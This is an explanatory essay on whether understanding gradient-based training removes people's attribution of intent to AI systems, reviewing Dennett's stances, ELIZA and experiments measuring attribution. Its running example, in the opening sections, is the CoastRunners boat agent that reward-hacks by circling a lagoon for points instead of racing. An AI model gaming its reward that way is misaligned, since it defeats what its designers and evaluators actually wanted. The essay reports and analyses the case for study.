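# Whether knowing how an AI system was trained removes the appearance of intent in its behaviour

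## The question and the ideas it depends on

Attribution of intent is an observer's judgement that a system acts for a goal of its own. People constantly make this judgement about AI systems, as when they say a program wants a reward, plans a move or deceives a user, and they can make it whether or not the system has any goal. Developers produce most of these systems by gradient-based optimisation, a numerical procedure that adjusts a network a little at a time until its outputs score well. A common view is that anyone who understands this procedure will, or at least should, stop seeing intent in the result. The question matters in practice to evaluators, who have to decide what to expect from a system after an odd or harmful action. Evaluators here are any people who judge an AI system from its behaviour, from study participants to professional incident investigators.

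### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a small case that illustrates most of the difficulty. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock down the same three targets, with each pass timed to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players did, and more than any boat could have earned by completing the course normally. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means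 getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend.

Viewers understandably say that the boat "wanted" points. It persisted through damage, timed its moves well, and ignored everything in the game that earned no points. In a person, all of that would be a sign of purpose. Some people who know how such agents are trained also talk this way. Jack Clark wrote the OpenAI post with Dario Amodei, and nine years later Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled the boat as "willing to keep setting itself on fire" for the sake of its goal, the high score. Anthropic, in a page on reward tampering, wrote that the AI "worked out" how to maximise its score. DeepMind (2020), which also knew how such agents are trained, used no such verb, writing that the extra reward for hitting blocks along the track "changed the optimal policy to going in circles". A policy is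 a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal one earns the most reward.

The verbs may be shorthand. Clark said his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware, so "willing" commits him to less than it would if he were describing a person. But he also called the high score the boat's goal, which by itself attributes intent to the boat.

### How gradient-based optimisation works

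A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a game screen or encoded text, and multiplies and adds them through many layers to produce numbers that select an action or a next word. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. They start at random values, so the first outputs are noise. To improve the outputs, the developer grades them with a single number, either a loss (lower is better) or a reward (higher is better). The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which that grade would change if only that parameter moved slightly. An update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss or raises the expected reward. Training repeats this update a very large number of times.

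A very simple network could have one parameter, *w*, and multiply its input by *w*. If *w* is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 3, the output is 1. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the update adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and *w* becomes 0.9. The same input now gives 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. Repeated updates bring *w* to 1.5, the correct multiplier, even though nobody specified that value.

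Language models get most of their training in a first phase, pretraining, on a large body of text. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Each update makes the real continuation somewhat more probable. People wrote most of that text, and it is full of wishes, plans and excuses, so a network that predicts it well will also produce sentences about such things.

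Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards rather than on correct answers to copy. The system acts and receives a reward from a game counter, a human rater or an automatic test. Updates then raise the probability of the actions that led to high reward. OpenAI trained the boat this way, though its post does not name the algorithm. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one common type of algorithm works. Suppose the boat meets a single fork in each game, and one parameter *θ* sets the probability *p* that it turns into the lagoon, by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). With *θ* at 0, *p* is one half. If the lagoon gives 12 points and the race gives 10, the expected reward is 11. The slope of expected reward with respect to *θ* is (12 − 10) × *p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.5. A step size of 0.4 moves *θ* to 0.2 and *p* to about 0.55, and further updates push *p* towards 1. A real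 algorithm has to estimate the slope from games the agent has played. Neither the finishing line nor a desire for points appears in this calculation.

That last observation does not show that the finished boat has no such desire. The calculation belongs to the network's training history, which consists of the data, objective, rewards and parameter updates that produced it. Run-time computation is what the finished network does internally when it turns an input into an action. Usually the parameters stay fixed once training stops, and the reward is no longer used because it served only to compute updates. Whatever keeps the boat circling after that is inside the network.

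The training history does not settle what the network computes while it circles. The network may track where points are available and steer accordingly. It would then be a goal-directed system, one whose actions change with circumstances in whatever way keeps bringing about the same outcome. Or it may have only a trained routine, tied to the look of that one lagoon, which would continue unchanged if someone moved the targets. Either network would get the same score in the lagoon, so training there could not select for one over the other. OpenAI's post explains that circling won out in training because it earned reward, but it reports no test that would distinguish the two possibilities.

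### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies an opponent might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from the machine's material state and the laws of nature, and can predict, for example, that an unplugged computer will not respond. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material details and assumes that the machine will do what it was designed to do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

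The intentional stance is the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent. One works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The word "intentional" can mislead newcomers because it has two senses, which Bridewell (2022) separates in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*. In Dennett's phrase it refers to mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and hopes, while in ordinary speech it means done on purpose.

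Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. The designers could better predict a program's moves by asking what the best move would be. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* extends the argument to large language models, on the grounds that developers train these models instead of programming them for a task, and that the resulting text is in practice hard to tell from a person's.

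The design stance has a different problem with the boat. OpenAI's researchers meant the agent to race, so someone predicting from that purpose would expect the boat at the finishing line. One could instead treat the reward as the real design and predict that the boat "will do whatever scores", but this is very close to "it wants points". Using either description, an observer would look for where the points are and expect the boat there, and both predictions will fail in the same way if the boat has only a trained routine.

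In Dennett's scheme, a person who knows the mechanism can still take the intentional stance. He called the choice of stance pragmatic and allowed the same person to switch at will, taking the intentional stance to play against a machine, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. He also argued that if we have reason to think natural selection shaped the creatures on a distant planet, we have reason to expect their behaviour to suit their needs, and so to expect predictions from beliefs and desires to work. Dennett was writing about evolution, but a similar inference is available for gradient-based optimisation. Knowing that a long process of optimisation for score produced the boat can give us a reason to predict its behaviour by treating points as its goal, at least in conditions like those it trained in.

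### Weizenbaum and the opposite expectation

The classic statement that explanation removes the impression comes from Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966), which predates Dennett's paper. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. His paper opened with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curio rather than as something intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to change readers' view of ELIZA in this way.

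ELIZA used a simple procedure. It scanned a sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a rule attached to that word, and rebuilt the pieces into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could discard the opening, swap the pronouns and add a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients largely by reflecting their own statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because, if a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. He noted that the speaker makes this assumption, and that whether it is realistic is a separate question.

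A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported an incident that fits badly with the maxim. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

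Popular accounts treat the story as stronger evidence than it is. It is one anecdote, told by the program's author. Berry and Ciston discussed whether the woman might be fictional or a composite of several users, although they later added that they were fairly certain of her name. More importantly, a request for privacy is poor evidence of what she believed about the program. A person may want her employer out of the room while she types about her private life, even if she thinks of the program as only a machine. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like belief may have been people following instructions. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* is more relevant because it reports that users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how the machine worked.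 But that account is later and second-hand, and feeling intimacy with a program is not the same as judging that it has a goal.

Even if the maxim held for ELIZA, it would not easily apply to a trained network. Weizenbaum explained ELIZA's run-time computation, and his readers could follow each rule from the input to the reply, so they could reasonably think "I could have written that". An account of gradient-based optimisation explains the training history but does not state the finished network's rules. Nobody can tell from the toy boat's update how the real boat timed its turns. Clark's description of present systems as "more akin to something grown than something made" fits this difference.

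### Three questions under one maxim

"To explain is to explain away" can be read as a prediction about observers, advice to them, or a claim about the machine, and each reading needs different evidence.

Whether people still attribute intent to a system after learning how it was trained is a psychological question. An experimenter can tell some people how the system came by its behaviour, tell others nothing, and compare what the two groups then say and predict. Clark's remark about the boat shows that at least one person who fully understood the training still used the language of intent, but it cannot show that he was right to do so.

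Whether an observer should keep attributing intent to a system depends on what its training history gives them reason to believe, which can differ from what is true of the system. Someone may stop believing that the boat "wanted points" on hearing that it is only the product of parameter updates, but the belief was true if the network does steer by where the points are. Someone else may have good grounds for the same belief after hours of watching the boat, and still be wrong because the network only contains a routine for one lagoon.

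Whether the system has intent depends on the system and on what one requires for intent. In 1971 Dennett said his definition did not claim that such systems really have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict behaviour. By 1981 he argued that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively by ascribing them is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". A critic who requires consciousness will deny that the boat has intent on either version, whatever it does when the targets move. Goal-directedness requires less than consciousness but more than one successful prediction, and an experimenter can test for it by moving the targets.

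## How attribution of intent is measured

Experimenters infer attributions of intent from what participants do, such as choosing a number on a scale, explaining an action or predicting the next one. Early work relied on free description. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Newer instruments give experimenters more control, but the results can depend heavily on which instrument they choose. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, report that when Banks gave people standard tests of how they reason about another agent's beliefs, they attributed mental states to social robots as readily as to humans. But when Banks asked outright whether a particular robot had a mind, roughly 60 per cent said no.

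### Ratings of mental capacities

In the simplest method, participants read about an agent or see a picture of it, then rate how capable it is of things such as planning, remembering or feeling pain. Researchers average the ratings, or look for groups of capacities whose ratings rise and fall together. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) and Weisman and colleagues (2017) used ratings of this kind, as did Chen and colleagues in a 40-item survey about language models. According to Stuart and Kneer, the 2,399 people in the Gray survey rated a social robot higher than chimpanzees, dogs, babies and frogs on a group of capacities that included self-control, planning and thought.

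Stuart and Kneer point out that a capacity is not a mental state. Someone can think that the CoastRunners boat is able to plan without thinking that it was planning anything when it turned into the lagoon, and attribution of intent is about that particular turn. Averaging ratings over many items can also mislead. If an explanation lowers the ratings for pain and joy but not for planning, the average falls even though the participant may see as much intent as before.

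Some questionnaires ask even vaguer questions, such as how much a face looks as if it has a mind, or whether the agent would feel pain if it tripped. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that answers to such general questions do not show how participants connect the robot's supposed mental states to what it does.

### The InStance Test

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, wrote a questionnaire about specific actions. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub in an everyday scene, above a slider with a sentence at each end. One sentence describes the scene in terms of mental states (mentalistic) and the other in terms of mechanisms (mechanistic). In one item, iCub leans towards a human opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. The mentalistic sentence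 describes iCub as trying to cheat, and the mechanistic one is "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The slider starts in the middle, and participants move it towards the sentence they find more plausible. Each item is scored from 0 at the mechanistic end to 100 at the mentalistic end, and a participant's score is the average over all items.

In the first study, 106 Italian speakers averaged 40.73, somewhat on the mechanistic side. Averages varied widely by scene, from 10.07 to 78.16. Participants who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.83). Marchesi and colleagues also showed that the overall average was reliably above zero, but this result is easy to obtain, because the average would be zero only if every participant pushed the slider fully to the mechanistic end in every scene.

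An average score near 50 usually reflects disagreement between participants rather than indecision. One item averaged 50.28 with a standard deviation of 41.71, which is possible only if many participants answered near the two ends of the scale. Among the 89 people who had no familiarity with robots, 62 had averages on the mechanistic side and 27 on the mentalistic side. The 17 who had some familiarity scored slightly lower on average (36.69 against 41.50), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the group was too small to support a firm conclusion. Familiarity with robots is also different from knowing how a particular behaviour came about.

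The mechanistic sentences are a weak point. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic) without seeing the photographs. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. Marchesi and colleagues then rewrote 15 pairs. Datteri thinks the problem is more than wording. In one scene, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her, and the mechanistic option is that iCub tracked her hand movements. He argues that to track a movement, a robot needs an internal representation that changes as the hand moves, which is close to a mental state with content.

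He also questions whether the two ends of the slider exclude each other, since a person can think of a robot's beliefs and desires as parts of a mechanism. Someone who accepts both sentences has to put the slider near the middle, as does someone who accepts neither. If a study then explains how the robot works, a person who accepts both may find the mechanistic sentence more plausible and move the slider towards it without giving up the mentalistic one. Her score would fall as if she had stopped attributing intent. Rating each sentence on its own scale would avoid the problem.

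### Explanations in people's own words

Researchers can also ask participants to explain what they saw in their own words. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people saw short driving scenes from a set of 14 and explained what a blue car did. Another 382 people then rated the explanations for quality, trustworthiness and how much they seemed to fit each type of explanation.

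Gyevnar and colleagues distinguished four types of explanation. A teleological explanation, called purposive here, cites a goal, purpose or function. A mechanistic one cites an earlier cause, as when a car stops because it has run out of petrol. Counterfactual explanations describe how things could have gone differently, and descriptive ones only restate what happened. Participants were as likely to mention the mental states of autonomous vehicles as those of human drivers. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy people found an explanation was how purposive it seemed.

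The wording of a prompt can lead participants to mention purpose in their answers. One prompt asked them to explain why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal", so participants who mentioned a goal may only have been following the wording of the question. The mechanistic prompt asked how the car "was influenced" to act. Because that wording does not supply a goal, purposive language in response to it is better evidence that participants attributed intent to the car.

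The definition of a purposive explanation is also broader than attribution of intent, because Gyevnar and colleagues include functions, such as traffic laws existing to prevent accidents. A participant who says the car stopped "to let the pedestrians cross" may mean that the car had this aim or that its engineers built it to stop for pedestrians. Only the first meaning attributes a goal to the car. The quality ratings measure attribution even less directly, because a reader can find a purposive explanation helpful without believing that the car has purposes.

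Researchers can recover some of this detail by recording more than the type of explanation. Stuart and Kneer cite work by de Graaf and Malle in which people used the same kinds of mental-state explanation for robot and human behaviour but mentioned needs and wants less often for robots. Marchesi and colleagues describe an experiment whose participants gave similar explanations for a person and a humanoid robot but were less confident about the robot.

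### Predictions when circumstances change

Heider thought intentional action could be recognised by what he called equifinality, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises as the means varying while the intention stays the same. This suggests asking participants to predict what an agent will do when its usual means stop working or a better one appears. If the targets move to another inlet, an observer who thinks the boat is after points should expect it to follow them, while one who thinks it has only a trained routine should not.

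Experimenters can use this method even with people who cannot speak. Datteri describes an experiment by Gergely and colleagues (1995) with 12-month-old infants. One group repeatedly saw a ball take a curved path round an obstacle to reach a point. For the other group the obstacle was behind the ball, so the same curve served no purpose. Both groups then saw the scene with no obstacle in the way. The infants who had seen the ball avoid an obstacle were more surprised when it took the familiar curved path than when it took a new, straight one. They seem to have expected the ball to take the most direct route to the point rather than repeat its earlier movement.

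Inverse planning, the subject of work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), is a formal model of this kind of reasoning. Planning starts from a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts from observed actions and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before watching, and P(actions | goal) is how probable the actions would be for a roughly rational agent with that goal. In an invented example, an observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the boat is trying to finish the race and 0.2 that it is trying to collect points. She assumes that an agent takes the turning that suits its goal 88 per cent of the time. The boat then turns into the lagoon, which has a probability of 0.88 if its goal is to collect points and 0.12 if its goal is to finish. The probability of the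 points goal therefore rises to (0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12), or about 0.65. A second such turn raises it to about 0.93.

Both hypotheses in this calculation are goals, so the observer will always attribute a goal to the system. To represent an observer who doubts that there is intent, the modeller has to add a third hypothesis, that the system is following a trained routine. Seeing more turns into the same lagoon would not help the observer choose between a routine and a goal of collecting points, so the experimenter needs to ask about the changed case.

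Predictions can also show whether people assume that a system acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Datteri argues that the InStance Test leaves out this half of the intentional stance and covers only the attribution of mental states. His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Two people could choose the same sentence on a questionnaire, saying that it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in the kitchen, but one might expect it to do whatever is most rational while the other expects it to follow fixed rules, some of which might make it turn round and stop.

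A person can also predict that a thermostat will bring a room back to 20 degrees without thinking that it desires anything. A correct prediction about the moved targets therefore shows that the participant expects the boat to be goal-directed, but not that she attributes mental states to it. For an evaluator deciding what precautions to take, it may be more useful to know whether she expects goal-directed behaviour than whether she attributes mental states.

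### Brain responses to irony

Self-report depends on what participants are willing and able to say, so some researchers have looked for a measure that does not. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage changes at the scalp. Participants read short dialogues in Chinese. In one, a person says that she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The reply makes sense as irony if whoever replied meant the contradiction, and as a mistake if not. The researchers told 30 participants that a human had written the replies and told 29, who read the same text, that an AI companion had.

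The researchers compared the response to the key word, here "healthily", after an ironic and a literal set-up. They focused on the P200, measured from 150 to 300 milliseconds after the word, which reflects early detection of a mismatch, and the P600, measured from 450 to 900 milliseconds, which reflects later work to reinterpret the sentence. Irony increased both, but less when participants believed that an AI had written the reply. It increased the P200 by 0.50 microvolts for the supposed human and 0.21 for the supposed AI, and the P600 by 0.62 and 0.35.

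Participants later reread the dialogues and classified the replies that did not fit. They classified 842 of the human replies as ironic and 177 as misunderstandings, compared with 634 and 455 of the AI replies. Rao and colleagues concluded that people take a partial intentional stance towards AI.

The classification results are easier to interpret than the EEG results. People explained identical replies differently depending on who they thought had written them, which is a clear effect of belief on attribution. But Rao and colleagues count "misunderstanding" as a denial of intent, when it denies only that the contradiction was deliberate. A participant who says the AI misunderstood may still think it was trying to understand.

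The EEG evidence has a more serious ambiguity, because Rao and colleagues interpret a smaller P600 difference in two ways. The difference was smaller for the AI than for the human, which they took as a sign that people attributed less intent to the AI. Within the AI group, it was also smaller for people who rated AI as more sincere and trustworthy, which they took to mean that these people found the irony easier to process. If both interpretations are right, the size of the difference alone cannot show how much intent people attributed.

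### Literal and figurative attribution

People say that a car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it has desires. An attribution is literal if the speaker would stand by the claim that the system has the mental state, and figurative if the speaker uses the word only as shorthand for the system's behaviour. Clark's remark that the boat was "willing" to set itself on fire could be either. Dennett's intentional stance allows for something in between, because a person can use it to predict what a system will do without deciding whether the system literally has the mental state.

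Datteri notes that the InStance Test cannot distinguish a literal attribution from one made only to explain or predict behaviour, and thinks that this rarely matters for the questions researchers use the test to answer. But it does matter when studying the effect of learning how a system was trained. A person who learns this might stop meaning her attributions literally but keep using the same words, or she might become more careful with words she had never meant literally.

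Stuart and Kneer tested the figure-of-speech explanation directly. They recruited 614 people in the United States and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read a story about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or an AI-equipped robot able to make its own decisions. He either knew or did not know about the pollution, and at the end either many people fell ill or rain diluted the fertiliser. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to.

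The next screen showed four versions of the claim together: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that if people meant "knew" only figuratively for the robot, they would prefer the version in quotation marks or the more cautious "had information". The wording made a small difference overall, but there was no significant evidence that its effect depended on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot (p = .390). Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really do attribute knowledge to robots and are unwilling to treat it as a metaphor.

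That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. In the relevant versions, the story includes the words "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agree that the robot knew may only be repeating what they read. Participants also rated each wording separately instead of choosing between them. They could agree with both, because anyone who knows something also has information about it.

If participants had understood the quotation marks as "not really", they should have found them out of place in the human version, where the employee plainly did know. But wording had only a small effect overall, and the pattern did not clearly differ for the human. Many participants may not have read the quotation marks as a sign of metaphor, in which case the test could hardly have detected figurative use. A non-significant result is also weak evidence that two patterns are the same.

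The item on whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater is more relevant to attribution of intent. Average agreement was below the midpoint for all three agents, even when the story said Jarvis knew what would happen. Stuart and Kneer offered the alternative wordings only for knowledge, so their experiment does not show whether people mean it literally when they say a machine wants something.

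Some evidence also suggests that moral judgement affects these ratings. When the robot knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants attributed less knowledge to it than to the human (p = .027). When nobody fell ill, there was no significant difference (p = .910), although whether people fell ill cannot change what the robot knew beforehand. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm people look for a human to hold responsible and so play down the robot's part. The overall analysis found no significant interaction, so the pattern needs replication, but it is a reason to be cautious about ratings made after an accident.

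### The same behaviour with different explanations

To test whether an explanation changes how people attribute intent, an experimenter has to vary the explanation and keep the behaviour the same. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for doing this. A simulated wheeled robot runs errands in a bookshop or a small house, such as going to the shelf of wellness books. A language model supplies the robot's side of a conversation in one of three styles. In the intentional style, the robot talks about what it believes and intends. In the teleological style, it describes the goal and function of each movement, and in the mechanistic style, it gives coordinates and motor commands. Participants would see a video of the errand either alone or with one of these conversations, and researchers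 would compare the mental states that participants attribute to the robot.

Pisaneschi and colleagues report sample conversations but no ratings from participants, so there is no evidence yet from the platform about attribution. The samples also suggest that the robot's replies need changes before ratings are collected. When the user asks the mechanistic robot about its goal, it answers "My goal is to arrive at the current target location", although this condition is meant to leave out purpose. In another reply it gives the coordinates of the wellness shelf as if they were velocities, so it explains the mechanism incorrectly. The intentional version adds content of its own, such as calling the bed a cosy spot to rest. A difference between the groups could then come from the charm of the intentional version or the confusing numbers in the mechanistic one.

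Pisaneschi and colleagues say that the robot's behaviour stays constant across the styles, but the language model that picks its actions also receives the current style as an input, so the behaviour could vary with the style. An experimenter could remove this risk by recording one video and pairing it with each of the three conversations. The mechanistic style would still describe only run-time operations, so researchers studying the effect of training history would need to add an explanation of how the system learned its behaviour.

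### One participant and two instruments

Such a study should use more than one measure, because learning how a system was trained may change one and not another. In an invented example, Ana watches the boat circle in the lagoon. On a slider from "the boat is carrying out a learned response" (0) to "the boat wants points" (100), she chooses 70. She also gives an 80 per cent chance that the boat will follow the targets if someone moves them to another inlet. After hearing an accurate account of gradient-based optimisation, she moves the slider to 30 but still gives an 80 per cent chance that the boat will follow the targets.

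The explanation changed which description Ana prefers but not what she expects the boat to do. She may have stopped believing literally that it wants anything and still find the goal useful for prediction. She may have guessed what the experimenter hoped to hear. Or she may accept both descriptions, and the account of training may only have made the mechanistic one more convincing. Having her rate each description separately could identify this last case. If her agreement with "the boat wants points" stays at 5 out of 7 while her agreement with the mechanistic description rises from 3 to 6, she has not stopped attributing a desire to the boat. Her prediction cannot distinguish these possibilities, because she could expect the boat to follow the targets without attributing any desire to it.

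Another participant, Ben, starts with the same two answers. After the explanation he leaves the slider at 70 but lowers his prediction to 20 per cent. He still says that the boat wants points, perhaps as a figure of speech, but he now expects it to keep circling in an empty lagoon. An experimenter who used only the slider would conclude that the explanation had affected Ana and not Ben, although only Ben now expects the boat to behave differently. To find out whether the explanation caused either participant's change, she would also need a group who answer before and after an equally long account of something irrelevant, such as the game's graphics.

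## What happens to attribution when people are told how a system works

Researchers have given people different accounts of an AI system and then measured how much mind, awareness or responsibility they attributed to it. Explaining how the system works has had little measurable effect on these attributions, while describing it as an agent has tended to increase them. But most of the explanations were brief and more about what a system does when it runs than how training produced it.

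### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested short videos about large language models. In November 2024 they randomly assigned adults in the United States with no specialist knowledge of AI or computer science to four groups. Three groups watched one video each and the fourth watched none. After exclusions, 470 people remained, about 117 per group. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

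The videos follow Dennett's three stances. In the machine video, the narrator explains that a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the input and repeats. Her example is a sentence about a favourite summer activity, missing its last word. The model picks one of the most probable words, so it might finish the sentence with "beach" one time and "mountains" another. The tool video covers what language models are useful for and how to write a good request. The companion video presents language models as social partners with agency and intentions.

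People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for the other three groups combined. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so these viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine video did not detectably lower attribution. The group that watched nothing averaged 2.44, and the machine and tool groups together averaged about 2.38, calculated from the published averages.

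Inattention probably doesn't explain why the machine video did not noticeably change people's ratings of mental capacities. Compared with people who saw no video, those who saw it felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

The study could easily have missed a modest fall, though. Chen and colleagues planned for at least 90 people per group, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference between group averages equal to half the standard deviation of individual scores (a Cohen's *d* of 0.5). With 117 per group, a simple comparison of two groups has about a 63 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and only about a one in three chance of detecting 0.2. The paper's confidence intervals are also roughly compatible with the machine and tool videos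 having lowered the average by a quarter of a point, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

The ratings for intentions also had little room to fall. The study sorted the capacities into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. On a scale that starts at 1, participants gave the cognitive capacities an average of 4.60, the emotional ones 1.75 and the physiological ones 1.12. "Having intentions" was in the emotional group, along with having free will, having thoughts and holding beliefs. Among people who had not seen the companion video, the emotional group averaged 1.62, so many of them must already have been choosing the lowest rating, which no explanation could have reduced. A fall would be more likely to show up among people who had just watched a system do something that looked deliberate, such as the CoastRunners boat timing its turns.

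All three videos also included a primer on how language models learn from data, so comparing one video with another cannot isolate the effect of knowing about training. Comparing them with the no-video group cannot isolate it either, because that group missed the rest of the narration as well as the primer. The primer does not cover gradient-based optimisation. In the machine video, the narrator says that the model predicts a word and can compare its prediction with the real one, but not that an update then changes the model's parameters. Without that step, a viewer could easily picture a student checking answers against a key.

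The pictures may account for part of the rise in the companion group, because the companion video showed the language model as a robot figure, while the machine and tool videos showed it as a labelled box.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised attribution. These participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One stated that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the videos. But people who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared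 with 62 per cent among all participants.

The machine video therefore seems to have made people somewhat more careful with bad reasoning, although it did not detectably change what they said about a language model's mind. This effect is useful, but it does not show whether they expected Theta to pursue a goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that videos like their machine and tool ones might help prevent inflated public beliefs about AI. Their results better support the narrower advice not to present language models as companions, since neither the machine video nor the tool video clearly lowered attribution below that of people who watched no video.

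### Explanations with and without mental verbs

A written explanation can describe the same system with or without mental verbs. Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Mindful Explanations*, adapted Stuart and Kneer's story about the polluting fertiliser, replacing Jarvis with an AI model that manages the potato fields. One version gave no explanation of the model. In a second, the model "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution, wording that the researchers had found in published papers on explaining AI systems. In a third, which avoided such verbs, the model takes agricultural data as input, performs calculations to find the fertiliser that maximises yield, and produces output that the information about pollution influences. Two further versions reproduced the original robot story. After exclusions, 199 people remained, about 40 per version.

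Participants rated how aware the system was of the potential outcome. Those who read the version with mental verbs rated its awareness 0.84 standard deviations higher than those who read no explanation (95 per cent interval 0.41 to 1.28). Those who read the mechanistic version rated it 0.23 standard deviations higher than those who read no explanation, but the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with a small fall, no change or a moderate rise.

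The 0.84 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of mental verbs. The text says that the model considers the pollution, so participants could answer by repeating it, as they could with "Jarvis knows this" in the original story.

Unlike the baseline, the mechanistic version also states that information about the pollution reaches the model and affects its output, and a sensible reader might infer more awareness from that. It also says that the calculations are "to find" the best fertiliser, so the model still appears to have a goal. Accounts of gradient-based optimisation often have this problem. "The network learned to maximise its score" gives the network an aim without using any word for a belief or desire. A description can avoid this by saying that the parameters change after each batch of games in whatever direction raises the expected score.

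Hindennach and colleagues also asked how responsible the system was, told participants that the AI experts behind it knew about the side effects, and then asked again. They conclude that the mental verbs led people to keep holding the system responsible even after considering the experts. The evidence is thin, because the estimate of 0.46 standard deviations has an interval from −0.17 to 1.08. In the first round, the wording that had clearly made people judge the system more aware barely changed how responsible they held it (0.18, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.72), so an experiment that measured only responsibility would have missed most of the explanation's effect.

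Another experiment on wording, by Petersen and Almor, has this limitation. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. In one version, the model is an agent that "tried to provide" advice from what it "knew" about users and made an error. In the other, it is an instrument that a company designed, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the model, the company and the patients were.

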